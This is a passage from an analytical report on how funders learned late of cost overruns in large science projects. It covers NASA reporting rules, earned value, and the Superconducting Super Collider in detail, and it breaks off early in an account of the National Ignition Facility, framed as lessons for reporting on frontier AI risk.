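# Late discovery of trouble in big science projects, and what it suggests for reporting on frontier AI risk

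## How a funder follows a large science project

Large science projects, such as particle accelerators, space telescopes and fusion reactors, often take ten years or more to build and can cost billions of dollars of public money. The governments that pay for them rely on the people who run each project to tell them how the work is going, and more than once they have learned of serious trouble long after people inside the project knew about it. Governments now depend in a similar way on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models and usually see the risks of those models first.

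A project's funder is the body that pays for it and can stop it. In the United States that is Congress, and at an international laboratory it is usually a council of member governments. In both cases, most of what the funder knows about the project reaches it through several intermediaries.

### From the engineer to the legislature

The reporting chain starts with engineers and builders, whose supervisors judge how much of each task is finished and what it has cost. Outside firms send the same kind of figures to the laboratory or main contractor, where a project manager combines them. NASA's project management requirements (NASA, 2024) set out the levels above the project manager, who works under a program manager and within one of NASA's field centers. Above them is a mission directorate, the headquarters division that sets project budgets. The Associate Administrator decides whether the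 most important projects may move to their next phase, and the Administrator answers to the President. The Department of Energy often hires a contractor to run the laboratory, and a department project office watches the contractor.

NASA's handbook for project managers (2024) describes what is reported up this chain and when. The table combines that account with the contractor reports that are standard on large government projects. GAO, the Government Accountability Office, is Congress's auditing agency.

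| Who receives it | What they receive | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Project manager | Contractors' cost performance reports: work planned, work finished, money spent | Monthly |
| Agency managers | Status reviews of the project | Monthly |
| Agency finance office | A data sheet with the current cost estimate, baseline, milestones and contract values | Quarterly |
| White House budget office | Updates on cost and schedule | Quarterly |
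| Congress | A report on each major project, sent with the budget request | Yearly, plus notices when growth or delay passes a set limit |
| GAO | Status presentations, cost and schedule data, review findings | Monthly to yearly, for an assessment it publishes each year |

Reports lose detail as they move up from the project to Congress. NASA's finance office extracts from the quarterly data sheets the summary figures that each outside reader needs, so a congressional committee sees a few totals, while the project manager sees every task. Congress created the yearly report in 2005, after GAO concluded that NASA's undisciplined cost estimating was leading to delays and cost growth.

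Large overruns and delays are supposed to be reported faster. Federal law on NASA, in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, makes one named person responsible for reporting them on each project with a life-cycle cost above $250 million. That person must notify the Administrator immediately on having reasonable cause to believe that development will cost at least 15% more than the baseline, or that a milestone will slip by six months or more. Written reasons must follow within 30 days, and the Administrator then has 15 days to pass them to Congress. If the Administrator finds that development costs will grow by more than 30%, NASA must stop spending on the project 18 months after reporting to Congress, except to close it down, unless Congress has authorized it to continue. The weakness is that the 45 days start only when the manager notifies the Administrator, and the law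 sets no deadline for the manager to conclude that an overrun or delay is coming.

Engineers can also raise concerns without going through the project manager. NASA has a formal procedure for dissent, and it funds certain engineering, safety and medical specialists, known as technical authorities, separately from the project. But the technical authorities' job is to protect safety and mission success, so they are less useful to an engineer who is worried about the budget.

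### Baseline, reserve and confidence

The baseline is the approved cost, schedule and scope against which managers and funders measure progress. For a large NASA project, the baseline report to Congress covers the project's purpose, its estimated cost with the reserves shown, its main milestones and a plan for managing its risks. NASA resets the baseline when development cost has grown by 30% or more, when events outside the agency justify it, or when the project has been altered or interrupted. A project that was years late against its old baseline can then be "on schedule" against the new one, so that claim means little without the date of the baseline.

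Reserve, or contingency, is money in the budget for likely problems that nobody has identified yet. NASA calls this "unallocated future expenses". Known problems and their costs belong in the plan itself, because reserve money spent on them is no longer available for surprises.

It also matters who holds the reserve. GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993), an audit of a particle accelerator then under construction in Texas, distinguishes a contingency fund held by the Energy Department, which could pay for additions to the project, from a management reserve held by the contractor, which paid for overruns. Reserves can also make it unclear what counts as over budget. GAO counted an overrun as soon as a task cost more than its baseline estimate, while the department counted one only when total spending on the finished work exceeded the estimate for that work, including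 contingency. People looking at the same figures could therefore disagree about whether the project had a problem.

How much reserve a project needs depends on how much risk of an overrun the funder will accept. The *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (ICRP) Final Report* (Ballhaus, Casani and colleagues, 2010) defines a 70% confidence budget as one that gives a project a 70% chance of finishing at or below it, and puts the implied reserve at roughly 20%. The report adds that Goddard, the NASA center in charge of the telescope, required a reserve of 25% in every budget year. The requirement is yearly because money set aside for 2013 cannot pay for a broken part in 2009. A manager with no reserve in a given year postpones work, which usually makes it cost more.

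NASA now applies the idea to cost and schedule together. Analysts attach costs to the tasks in the schedule, add the risks they have identified and calculate the chance that the project will meet both its budget and its completion date. Under the agency's 2024 rules, a project above $250 million should enter construction with a plan that has a 70% chance of meeting both. Officials must justify in writing any decision to approve a plan with a lower chance, or to fund the project at a level that gives it less than a 50% chance.

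A budget set at 70% confidence will prove too small three times in ten, even if the calculation behind it is sound. The calculation covers only the costs and risks that somebody entered, so a budget that leaves some out can be much less reliable. NASA's managers believed they had 70% confidence when they approved a badly understated budget for the Webb telescope in 2008.

One protection is an independent cost estimate, made by people who do not work for the project. Before NASA commits money to building anything projected to cost more than $250 million, the U.S. Code requires the Administrator to "conduct and consider" an independent analysis of its life-cycle cost and to report the results to Congress. The agency does not have to adopt the estimate and can ask for less.

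### Earned value and the tunnel

A funder can learn very little from spending figures alone, since a project can be under budget because it has done less work than planned. Earned value accounts for this by pricing the finished work at the rates in the plan. GAO explained it to Congress with the example of an imaginary tunnel. A contractor plans to dig 10,000 feet in a month for $10 million, but by the end of the month it has dug 7,000 feet and spent $8 million.

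Someone who compared only the budget with the bills would see $2 million left over. But 7,000 feet is 70% of the job, so the earned value is 70% of $10 million, or $7 million, and two subtractions show the real position:

- Schedule shortfall: $10 million planned − $7 million earned = $3 million of work not done.
- Overspend: $8 million spent − $7 million earned = $1 million.

Managers often express the overspend as a ratio, the cost performance index, which is earned value divided by money spent. Here it is 7/8, or 0.875: each dollar has bought 87.5 cents' worth of planned work. If that ratio holds to the end, the final cost is the original budget divided by the index:

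$10 million ÷ 0.875 = about $11.43 million.

Adding the money already spent to the cost of the remaining work gives the same answer. The contractor has spent $8 million, and the remaining 3,000 feet, budgeted at $3 million, will cost $3 million ÷ 0.875, or $3.43 million, for a total of $11.43 million. If the rest of the digging goes to plan instead, the tunnel will cost $11 million.

The two forecasts are close when most of the tunnel has been dug, but they differ more early in a project. For example, a $1 billion project that is one-tenth complete with the same index of 0.875 has earned $100 million and spent about $114 million. It will finish at about $1.01 billion if all the remaining work goes to plan, and at about $1.14 billion if the trend continues. Nearly all of that difference depends on a guess about work that nobody has started.

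Early cost trends can be unreliable. An Energy Department analyst told GAO that a meaningful trend needed six months of accurate data, and new cost reports typically took six to nine months to become complete and accurate. Start-up and design work can be unusually expensive, so early costs may not predict later ones. If the client adds work to the contract and nobody updates the baseline, the addition looks like an overrun. The department raised such objections about subcontractors that had spent less than 20% of their budgets.

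These points are fair, but any manager who would rather not act on a true warning can also make them. A funder that waits until the trend is beyond dispute will already have paid for a good part of the project.

The method also depends on measuring progress accurately. Progress on a half-finished design is harder to measure than feet of tunnel, and on the Texas project the managers of each account were to choose how to measure their own tasks. NASA requires earned value on projects above $250 million but exempts basic and applied research, presumably because such work has no firm plan to price it against.

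### Who checks from outside

An independent review is an examination of a project by people outside its management. These reviews differ in who picks the reviewers and who receives their findings.

NASA's regular check on a project is a standing review board, which reviews it at milestones such as the end of preliminary design. For the most important projects, the Associate Administrator, the mission directorate and the center director must all approve convening the review. Afterwards the board's chair and the project manager brief the agency's management councils. The board only advises, and it does not report to Congress, although GAO receives its final briefings. Members must follow conflict-of-interest rules, but NASA has brought them closer to people with a stake in their findings by moving management of the reviews from a separate assessment office to the mission directorates, which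 also set the projects' budgets.

When trouble arises between milestones, NASA's Administrator's office, a mission directorate or a center director can convene a panel, usually of board members and outside experts. The panel dissolves once the matter is settled. Legislators can press for one, as a senator did over Webb in 2010, but NASA still convened that panel and set its task.

Inspectors general work inside an agency but are not part of its management. The President appoints the inspectors general at NASA and the Energy Department with the Senate's consent, and they report to both the agency's head and Congress. They can open an audit without being asked.

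GAO works for Congress alone. The president appoints its head, the Comptroller General, to a 15-year term, which makes it hard for any one administration to pressure the office. Committees request audits of particular projects, and since fiscal year 2008 Congress has also directed GAO to assess NASA's major projects as a group. Of all these reviewers, GAO's auditors are the closest to the funder and probably the furthest from the work. They visit sites and read project documents, but they depend heavily on data that the agency supplies. When they want more than the standard set of data, they negotiate the terms with NASA at the start of the audit.

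### Reporting lag, and how news fails to arrive

The reporting lag is the time between the first written record of a problem inside a project and the day the funder learns of the problem. It starts from a written record because outsiders can check the date of a document. People often know of or suspect a problem before anyone writes it down, so the measured lag is a minimum.

The reporting rules allow some lag. Suppose a contractor's report in early March records a problem that will add 8% to a NASA project's cost and delay it by four months. Both figures are too small to require a special notice. The White House budget office may see the change in its next quarterly update, but NASA does not have to tell the committees of Congress until the yearly report arrives with the President's budget, normally in February, about eleven months after the contractor's report.

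Longer delays need further explanation. News can be hidden, misread or overruled, and the tunnel can illustrate each. News is hidden when someone keeps it from the next level, or words it so that the next level cannot recognize it. For example, the contractor has dug 7,000 feet and reports 9,000. News is misread when it arrives intact but the reader draws the wrong conclusion, as when an official sees that $8 million of the $10 million has been spent and thinks the tunnel is under budget. News is overruled when the reader understands it and sets it aside. For example, an independent estimator forecasts a cost of $11.43 million, and the agency understands the reasoning but still budgets $10 million because the contractor has promised to catch up.

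These problems need different remedies. When news is hidden, the remedy is better access or protection for the people who speak up. An agency that misreads the information it already has needs analysts, not more access. When officials understand an estimate but overrule it, neither access nor analysts will help much unless the estimate also goes directly to the funder.

The same warning can fail in different ways at different levels. If the agency sets aside the $11.43 million forecast and sends Congress only the $10 million figure, agency officials have overruled the warning themselves and hidden it from Congress. Anyone explaining why a warning failed therefore has to specify who had received it.

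## The Superconducting Super Collider, 1987 to 1993

Warnings about the Superconducting Super Collider, the Texas accelerator that GAO audited in 1993, stopped at different levels. Some cost increases did not appear in the contractor's books for a year or more. The largest early warning about cost reached Congress within months, but Congress kept funding the project for two more years.

The collider would have been the largest particle accelerator in the world. Two rings of superconducting magnets, in a tunnel 54 miles around, were to steer proton beams in opposite directions and make them collide so that physicists could study the basic constituents of matter. President Reagan endorsed the project in January 1987. Two years later the Department of Energy (DOE) hired the Universities Research Association (URA), a nonprofit group of 79 universities, to design and build the collider.

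URA already ran Fermilab, the government's accelerator laboratory in Illinois. In *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, testimony for GAO, Rezendes (1993) noted that URA had access to the scientists it needed but no procedures for running so large a project. It had to develop its accounting and management systems while the work was under way. The department had left little time to find anyone else. Bidders had three months to assemble a team with industrial partners, and only URA did so, according to Dylla (2016) in *Tunnel Visions*, a review of the history of the same name by Michael Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb.

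### The official cost, 1987 to 1991

When Reagan endorsed the collider, the department put its cost at $4.4 billion. Accounts of the same period also give $5.3 billion. Both figures are right, but the first is in 1988 dollars and the second is in current-year dollars, which include the inflation expected by the time each bill is due. Congress appropriates current-year dollars, so $5.3 billion was closer to what the project would require.

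By 1989 the official figure was $5.9 billion, a rise that The Scientist's *The High Cost of Bringing Up Baby* attributes to inflation over the eight years of construction. The $5.3 billion figure assumed that URA would finish in 1996, but the plan that the department replaced in 1991 had a completion date of 1998, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Super Collider to Cost $8.2 Billion*. GAO's *Super Collider Estimates and Germany's Industrially Produced Magnets* (1991) gives another series of figures, from $4 billion in 1984 to $5.1 billion in 1989. GAO warned that the department's many estimates were not necessarily comparable, because some left out costs and others covered different periods.

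By 1988, Congress had reason to doubt the laboratory's estimate of $3.9 billion to $4.8 billion for construction and start-up together. That year the Congressional Budget Office, working from the Department of Energy's record on earlier projects, estimated construction alone at $6.4 billion. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Summary Audit Report on Lessons Learned from the Superconducting Super Collider Project* (1996), the fullest official account of what went wrong, compares the two estimates.

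The big cost increase came from a redesign. In late 1989 Roy Schwitters, the laboratory's director, brought the department a more cautious design that would add over $2 billion. The laboratory wanted to raise the energy of the last booster accelerator, which would feed protons into the main ring, from 1 trillion to 2 trillion electron volts, widen the openings in the magnets, and lengthen the main ring from 52 to 54 miles. According to Dylla, the changes would have shortened the start-up period and given physicists more confidence of reaching full energy.

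The laboratory was recommending these changes while Congress was still debating whether it could afford $5.9 billion. Soon after President Bush signed that year's spending bill, the Washington Post reported on its front page that technical problems could add 30% to the cost. A senior Department of Energy official responded that the department would build the collider for $5.9 billion or not at all, according to *Looking Back* (1993), from the American Institute of Physics' policy newsletter. The department's *FY 1991 Congressional Budget Request* then stated that the design, cost and schedule were under revision.

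Three groups estimated the cost of the redesign in 1990. A subpanel of the department's High Energy Physics Advisory Panel (HEPAP) put it at about $8.6 billion, suggested another $300 million for detectors, and wanted 6 to 12 months added to the schedule. The department's independent cost estimators put it at $11.8 billion. The third group was a review committee from the Office of Energy Research, the headquarters office responsible for physics. The three estimates ranged from $8.4 billion to $11.8 billion, so the committee's was presumably the lowest.

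In January 1991 the department gave Congress an official baseline of $8.25 billion, often rounded to $8.2 billion, with completion in 1999. This was below all three reviews, though HEPAP's figure was only about 4% higher. In effect, the department took the low end of two similar estimates and set the third aside. Its independent estimators considered the laboratory's figures unachievable, and disagreed with the laboratory about magnets, detectors, contingency, inflation and the cost of likely delays. Officials had the estimators' reasoning, so the department knew of this warning and overruled it.

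The baseline also shows how much a stated cost can depend on whether it includes inflation and contingency. By GAO's breakdown, the components came to $6.12 billion in 1990 prices. Expected inflation added $1.28 billion and contingency another $843 million. People could accurately have put the cost of the same plan at $6.1 billion, $7.4 billion or $8.25 billion.

### What the baseline left out

All of these totals left out necessary costs that the department expected to pay from other budgets or expected others to pay. GAO listed the omitted costs in February 1993.

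| Cost outside the $8.25 billion | Approximate amount | Who was expected to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the two large detectors | $500 million | Mainly foreign governments |
| Running the laboratory before the collider started up | $400 million | The department's high-energy physics program |
| Infrastructure and general support | $125 million | Texas |
| The department's own oversight of the project, to 1999 | $118 million | The department |
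| Land | $60 million | Texas |
| Total | $1.2 billion | |

By June 1993 Rezendes put the detector item at $543 million, of which $99 million had no identified source. About half of the total omitted sum, some $600 million, was federal money that would have come from other parts of the budget.

Department officials told GAO that they had always left such costs out of accelerator estimates, and that the baseline report gave examples of them. Both points were true, but GAO had objected to the practice in April 1986, nine months before Reagan endorsed the collider, because the omissions made it hard for Congress to judge whether it could afford a project. A careful reader of the baseline report could learn that some kinds of cost were missing, but would have had to work out their total.

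Adding the $1.2 billion to the baseline gives $9.45 billion. If the independent estimators had counted every one of these items, the omissions would account for about a third of the gap between the official figure and $11.8 billion. The other $2.35 billion would come from disagreement about what the collider would cost to build.

### The hearing of May 1991

Congress learned of the $11.8 billion estimate before the auditors reported it. Members already had the figure when the investigations subcommittee of the House science committee spent five hours on the collider on May 9, 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Costly Super Collider Angers Panel*. The department called the figure misleading and pointed to differences in accounting, but this explanation did not satisfy several members. The newspaper dated the estimate to the previous fall, so Congress learned of it about eight months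 later at most.

Sherwood Boehlert, the subcommittee's senior Republican, accused the department of "clever evasions, wishful thinking, erroneous arithmetic, broken promises and outright lies." The chairman, Howard Wolpe, attacked the schedule, which allowed no time to fix problems in a project that depended on nearly 10,000 advanced magnets. Garry Gibbs, a department official, answered that the tight schedule was meant to keep costs down. GAO's auditors were also worried about the magnets, because the laboratory had asked companies for bids before it had built or tested a magnet of the current design.

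In April 1991, GAO suggested that Congress limit its risk by releasing money for the tunnel only after a string of the main magnets had passed a test above ground (GAO 1991). Congress did not attach that condition. For fiscal year 1992, it gave the project about $50 million less than the $534 million the Department of Energy had requested, but still much more than the year before.

The subcommittee was only one part of Congress, and its members did not control the budget. But by the summer of 1991, any member of Congress who read the newspapers could have known that the department's own estimators expected the collider to cost nearly $12 billion. By then the project had awarded 8,500 contracts in 43 states, and the *Los Angeles Times* wrote that its momentum might be almost unstoppable.

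### Who was watching the contractor

Reporting on the work itself was much weaker. Accelerator projects normally reported to one of the department's regional operations offices and to the Office of Energy Research, which ran regular reviews. Energy Secretary James Watkins, a retired admiral, took the collider out of that chain. When Schwitters arrived with the $2 billion redesign, Watkins sent two trusted aides from the nuclear navy to Texas and had them report directly to him, according to the historian Riordan, who worked in URA's Washington office in 1991.

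The department's reason was that headquarters could not act fast enough on a project of this size. Reporting directly to the top does get bad news there sooner, but the offices that Watkins bypassed also carried out routine checks, and nobody properly took over that work. The DOE Office of Inspector General gives an example. An agreement divided responsibility for the project's accounting between the operations office in Chicago and the project office in Texas. The Chicago office concluded that it did not have to review the financial systems of the contractor, URA, because the agreement did not mention those reviews. The project office did not do them either, because the rules assigned them to a chief financial officer. The department carried out its first routine reviews of URA's systems in 1993, four years into the project.

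The department also had very few people to check on the project. In March 1990 contractors had about 500 employees at the Texas site, while the department's project office there had one permanent employee and six support staff from Chicago. The posts of program manager in Washington, project manager in Texas and the division chiefs under the project manager were vacant. The department named a project manager that May, but other key posts were still empty in April 1991. With so few staff of its own, headquarters relied almost completely on the contractor for major decisions.

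In its reply to the Inspector General, the department accepted most of this. It agreed that taking the project out of the normal chain had disrupted oversight, that the usual Energy Research reviews had not happened, and that problems those reviews would normally have corrected were allowed to get worse.

By contrast, John Marburger, who chaired the board of trustees of the contractor, URA, complained that the department's oversight was heavy-handed and disruptive in an oral history interview, Hoddeson and Riordan's *John Marburger* (2009). The two complaints are compatible, because a secretary's personal representatives can intervene a great deal in a project without anyone auditing its accounts. According to Dylla's summary of the historians' account, the project ended up with four levels of management, two at URA and two at the department, that communicated badly with one another. Riordan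 judges that Watkins's direct line probably both helped and hurt.

### The control system

URA's contract required it to set up a cost and schedule control system to produce monthly reports of earned value and a forecast of the final cost. URA gave this low priority and assigned too few people to it, partly because it was still revising the breakdown of tasks that the system would be based on. It began training its managers to use the system in May 1992, more than three years after signing the contract.

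In April 1992, GAO told Congress in *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) that the Department of Energy had no integrated way to monitor the project's cost and schedule. The department objected that the auditors were relying on work from 1990. GAO checked again and reported in *Implementation of the Super Collider's Cost and Schedule Control System* (1992) that the system was still incomplete and might not yield a useful forecast until June 1993.

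In January 1993 URA delivered a complete monthly report, with a warning that the numbers were inaccurate and should not be used for analysis. The errors came from the accounts that fed the system, where divisions building magnets and accelerators had charged some of their expenses to management. Management costs therefore appeared to be 35% over baseline in 1990 and 89% over in 1991, while the magnets and accelerators seemed to cost less than they did. When Rezendes testified in June 1993, the system was running but its data were still unreliable.

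In the meantime, the department followed the project through monthly written reports from URA's managers and frequent meetings where supervisors described their progress. Few of these meetings left useful minutes, so GAO could not check what anyone had said. The project director considered these methods adequate. Yet the largest subcontractors were already producing cost reports, which the department had not been studying until GAO asked for an analysis. The people responsible for oversight had not worked out what the figures meant, though no one had hidden or overruled them.

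Other information was kept out of the records or altered. The DOE Office of Inspector General found that the construction subcontractor had changed its control reports after the fact. The changed reports showed the work on schedule and within budget, though a month earlier they had shown it $47.6 million over budget. URA also moved some construction costs into the accounts of other laboratory divisions, which made construction look cheaper.

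URA's management reserve, the account that paid for overruns, is a clear example of how an overrun could go unrecorded. In October 1992 the reserve had a reported balance of $2.1 million. That July, however, the department had approved $22 million of extra tunneling work to be paid from it, and the official in charge of the account had the information but had not entered it. The reserve was actually $19.9 million in deficit. By May 1993 URA acknowledged a deficit of $53 million, and GAO found another $22 million of charges and errors, for a total of $75 million. Since the reserve had no money of its own, Rezendes described the deficit as an undisclosed claim on the department's contingency fund.

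In July 1991 URA awarded two magnet development contracts for about $117 million more than the baseline allowed. It left the baseline unchanged, arguing that competition between the two companies would save the money later, and did not begin to record the increase until April 1993. For 21 months, the official estimate omitted a cost already in signed contracts. URA may have sincerely expected the savings, although its own later studies cast doubt on them. Rezendes thought URA should have recorded the increase at once and listed any hoped-for savings separately.

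These delays matter because the department was using the contingency fund as evidence that all was well. In its 1993 reply to GAO, which AIP printed, it said that the project was 16% complete and had used only 3.5% of its contingency. The claim accurately described the books. URA had also met all seven of its major milestones, and a test of a string of magnets had succeeded six weeks early.

### Auditors inside and outside

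A contractor's internal auditors should be among the first to find problems of this kind. Until 1992 the laboratory's audit manager was its only internal auditor. The department's rules required the audit manager to report to the head or deputy head of the organization, but the laboratory's reported to the head of its legal department. In 1992 URA added staff and had the manager report to the laboratory's director.

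Because the project's reports were incomplete, GAO's auditors depended on interviews to learn about site investigations, test results and internal estimates that nobody had yet written into a report. URA and the department had internal review staff sit in on those interviews. GAO objected but could not get the practice changed. It believed employees might not have spoken freely in front of those staff.

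The restrictions were tightest in the division responsible for the magnets, the riskiest part of the machine. That division also marked documents as confidential commercial information, which delayed their release and left auditors less time to follow up. Most of the markings were removed when GAO met URA and the department at the end of the audit. GAO does not say what it would have heard in private, so it is impossible to know how much these practices concealed. But the restrictions meant that GAO, the outside body closest to Congress, had to rely on conversations that the project was supervising.

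### The construction trend

The most contested number in GAO's audit came from the construction subcontractor, a partnership of Parsons Brinckerhoff and Morrison Knudsen. By August 1992 it had spent about $141 million and was $47 million over the baseline for the work it had done. The forecast uses the same method as the tunnel example in the previous section:

- Earned value: $141 million − $47 million = about $94 million.
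- Overspend: $47 million ÷ $94 million = about 50%, or 51% on the unrounded figures.
- Forecast overrun: 51% of the $1.25 billion baseline = about $638 million. The department's analysts, working from more exact data, got $631 million, which GAO reported as about $630 million.

The department produced this projection at GAO's request, and it was the lowest of the cost projections the department supplied for this contract. Work was also 19% behind schedule. Similar projections for two magnet development contracts showed overruns of $53 million (25%) and $25 million (37%).

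The Department of Energy said it was too early to project a trend, since the subcontractor had spent only 11% of its budget. The Universities Research Association prepared its own analysis, which assumed no further cost increases and projected that the contracts would stay within their baselines.

There were reasons to expect some improvement, since part of the early excess was for design and engineering services, and the department was rewriting the contract to control costs. But URA was willing to extrapolate from good early results. Its first five tunnel contracts had come in a total of $31 million below baseline, and from that its managers estimated savings of $58 million across all ten. GAO found $56 million of additional tunnel costs that would use up nearly all of those savings.

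Department officials also promised that the total could not rise because they would build to cost, postponing or dropping parts of the project if money ran short. The parts most likely to be affected were the two detectors, the instruments that record the collisions. They would cost about $1.1 billion, but the baseline included only $596 million for them. The project director suggested postponing one until the collider was running, although installing it later could have shut the machine down for up to two years. Managers who build to cost can report that a project is within budget while delivering less than its funder agreed to buy. GAO concluded that the policy mostly postponed costs.

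By June 1993 there was less disagreement about the early trends. URA gave GAO documents that listed possible increases of $2 billion across the whole project. URA and department officials called the figures preliminary but accepted about $600 million of the increases as realistic, possibly offset by up to $200 million in savings. The project director said the baseline had underestimated URA's labor costs alone by about $200 million. More than 80% of the project remained to be built, and increases on this scale would have used up most of the contingency.

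### The missing foreign money

About $2.6 billion of the $8.25 billion was supposed to come from outside the federal government. Texas had pledged up to $1 billion and was paying. According to GAO's *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992), the department sought $1.7 billion from foreign governments and by the end of fiscal year 1992 had about $15 million in pledges and contributions from India, Russia and China, all in labor and materials rather than cash.

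The department had understood the problem for some time. At the May 1991 hearing, Boehlert and Wolpe released an internal document, sent to the White House the previous fall, in which officials conceded that the United States might have to pay most of the cost for several years. Milner, a physicist at the laboratory from 1990 to 1994, recalled in *Issues that pushed the SSC's demise* (2017) that the staff were also quite aware of how hard it was to attract foreign partners. But Watkins did not tell Congress until January 1993, more than two years after the internal document, that the department was confident of only $400 million by 1999. The remaining $1.3 billion had to come from elsewhere.

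Some of the expected foreign contributions had little basis. The $25 million hoped for from Canada was more than Canada's entire annual budget for high-energy physics. British officials said they had never committed anything and would have spent such a sum on Europe's own planned accelerator. Japan, the one country that might have paid a large share, wanted to see firm support in Congress first, while Congress wanted to see foreign money. Riordan adds that the Reagan administration had sold the collider as an American project to restore American leadership, which made it hard for the next administration to offer it to other countries as a joint project.

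### Two estimates in the summer of 1993

In April 1993 President Clinton proposed to spread the spending over more years. The budget gave the collider $640 million for 1994 and less than $600 million in each of the next three years, which would delay completion by three years. The department expected the delay to add about $2 billion, give or take 20%. GAO's *Super Collider* (1993), published that May, added the low end of that range, $1.6 billion, to the $8.25 billion baseline and $1.2 billion the baseline had left out, for a total of at least $11 billion.

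The new Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, ordered a separate review. According to AIP's *DOE Committee Reviews SSC Cost and Schedule* (1993), a committee of 75 people from the department, its laboratories, the Defense Department and private industry had less than three weeks, from July 13 to July 31, to do the work. The committee accepted URA's claim that about 20% of the project was finished, but found progress very difficult to track and judged the management systems to be of only "marginal usefulness." It adjusted the baseline to $8.47 billion and identified $1.5 billion of risks. In August it concluded that unless management took significant action, the collider could cost $9.95 billion and finish about a year late.

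This figure and GAO's measure different things, so the gap of over $1 billion in this one's favor is misleading. The committee had no time to consider the president's slower funding. It also identified the costs of a second detector, spare parts, laboratory operations and additional contingency, but did not include them. Adding only the $2 billion for slower funding brings its figure to about $12 billion. However, the committee also did not count savings that a better design or leaner staffing might have produced.

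Both totals were close to the $11.8 billion that the department's estimators had proposed in 1990. This does not prove the estimators right, because they had allowed something for delay but could not have known of Clinton's budget. Congress stopped the project when it was about one-fifth complete, so nobody knows what it would have cost.

### The votes

GAO warned in April 1992 testimony that the more Congress invested, the more likely it was to keep paying even if costs rose and foreign money never came. But on June 24, 1993, the House voted to end the project.

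Six days later John Dingell, who chaired the House energy committee and had voted against the collider, held an eight-hour hearing on URA's management. AIP's *SSC Contract Management is the Focus of Dingell Hearing* (1993) reports poor accounting and questionable spending on furniture, plants and entertainment, but no proof of outright fraud. O'Leary told the committee that URA's management and its resistance to investigators were "unacceptable," and later decided to bring in another contractor for construction. The hearing hurt the project, but it came too late to explain the June vote.

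The Senate was friendlier to the collider, and supporters on the appropriations committees tried to use that by keeping critics out of the conference where the two chambers settled the energy budget. The conference then restored the project's funding in full. In October the House rejected the deal by 282 votes to 143. The conference met again, with Boehlert and another opponent present, and agreed to close the project. The law ending it took effect on October 28, 1993, after about $2 billion had been spent, including Texas's share.

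### Why Congress cancelled it

The DOE Office of Inspector General later broke down the cost growth by cause. The last column of the table, added for this report, shows when Congress could have known about each part of the growth.

| Cause | Added to the $5.9 billion | When Congress could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Larger accelerator, wider magnets, more ambitious detectors | $2.3 billion | By January 1991 |
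| Known costs that the estimate left out | $1.2 billion | In part by January 1991, in full by February 1993 |
| Risks that could become costs if nobody managed them | $1.5 billion | August 1993, with warnings from 1990 |
| Slower funding | $2.0 billion | April 1993 |

The four items add up to $7 billion, bringing the total to $12.9 billion. Late discovery is a poor explanation for most of the increase. Congress knew the redesign's cost more than two years before it voted, and Congress and the president themselves slowed the funding. Congress had given the project $182 million, or 15%, less than the department requested for 1992 and 1993, and each year of delay cost about $400 million.

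The department later argued that slower funding had caused much of the real increase in cost, and that a dependable control system would have been valuable but would not have prevented the major increases. The Inspector General answered that slower funding accounted for only $2 billion. On the auditors' own figures, the department was largely right about the control system, since the redesign and the slower funding together account for over 60% of the growth, and monthly reports would not have prevented either. But the department admitted that without a working system it could not respond credibly to allegations of mismanagement and overruns, and by 1993 it needed to persuade a House that was looking for things to cut.

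The deficit probably mattered more than any audit. AIP counted 81 of 113 voting first-term members against the collider, many of them elected on promises to reduce spending. If that count refers to the October vote, longer-serving members also opposed the project, by 201 to 111. Few opponents attacked the physics. Boehlert called it good science that "simply is not affordable." The space station had many of the same problems but survived that year, which AIP attributed to its supporting far more jobs in more parts of the country. Riordan (2000), in *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider*, also considers the end of the Cold War important because it changed the country's priorities for science just as pressure to reduce the deficit was growing.

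The lack of foreign money made each of these problems worse because it raised the federal share and let opponents point to a broken promise. The department argued that requiring firm commitments before construction would have let foreign governments veto an American project. That objection is fair, but without those commitments the department was counting on $1.7 billion that no government had agreed to pay.

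Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb attribute the collider's cancellation to rising costs, the missing partners, the politics of the deficit and failures of management, including the laboratory's inability to attract and keep experienced accelerator designers after the project moved to Texas. They suggest that building at Fermilab, with its existing machines and staff, would have been wiser. CERN, the European laboratory, built its Large Hadron Collider at its existing site, and that project survived a cost overrun. In *A Bridge Too Far* (Physics Today, 2016), Riordan went further, arguing that the Super Collider was beyond the management capacity of American high-energy physics and that a smaller machine would have been much more achievable. On that view, the decisive mistake was the machine's size, which its backers had chosen before URA had a contract or any costs to report.

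## The National Ignition Facility, 1998 to 2000

By December 1998 the manager in charge of lasers at a government laboratory in California had evidence that its largest project, the National Ignition Facility (NIF), was far over budget. Congress did not officially learn of this until September 1999. In the meantime the laboratory's director and the Energy Secretary both said the project was on budget. The managers who first received the warning did not pass it on for six months, whereas officials had considered the high estimate for the Super Collider before setting it aside.

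NIF is a stadium-sized laser that focuses 192 beams on a capsule of hydrogen fuel no bigger than a peppercorn. The goal is ignition, a fusion reaction that releases at least as much energy as the laser delivers. Because the United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons, the Department of Energy wanted another way to study the conditions of a nuclear explosion. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which the University of California ran under contract to the department, designed and built the laser.

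### The first budget

GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000), an audit that House members requested after the overrun became public, gives the fullest account of who knew what. The Department of Energy approved the project in 1995 at about $1.1 billion, with another $1 billion for supporting research in a separate budget. In 1997 it raised the project's cost to $1.2 billion and moved completion from 2002 to 2004.

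Officials at the department and the laboratory told GAO they had known the laser would cost more than the first budget. They accepted the figure because they believed Congress would not fund a higher one, and because the project was so important to the laboratory's future. The budget included a contingency of 15%, although the department's guidelines suggested 20% to 40%. A task force of the Energy Secretary's advisory board later said that 15% might suit "an apartment building", according to AIP's *Reports Blame Mismanagement for NIF Delay and Cost Overruns* (2000).

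So officials were already withholding information from Congress in 1995. GAO learned this from interviews, not from a dated document, so it cannot be used to measure a reporting lag. The written warnings began in 1998.

### The timeline

In the summer of 1998 a list of technical threats to the project showed a possible overrun of $100 million. That September a deputy to the laser director, worried about progress, asked a laboratory engineer to investigate. The table is based on GAO's reconstruction of events, with the public announcement added at the end.

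| Date | Inside the laboratory | Outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1998 | Threat list shows a possible $100 million overrun | |
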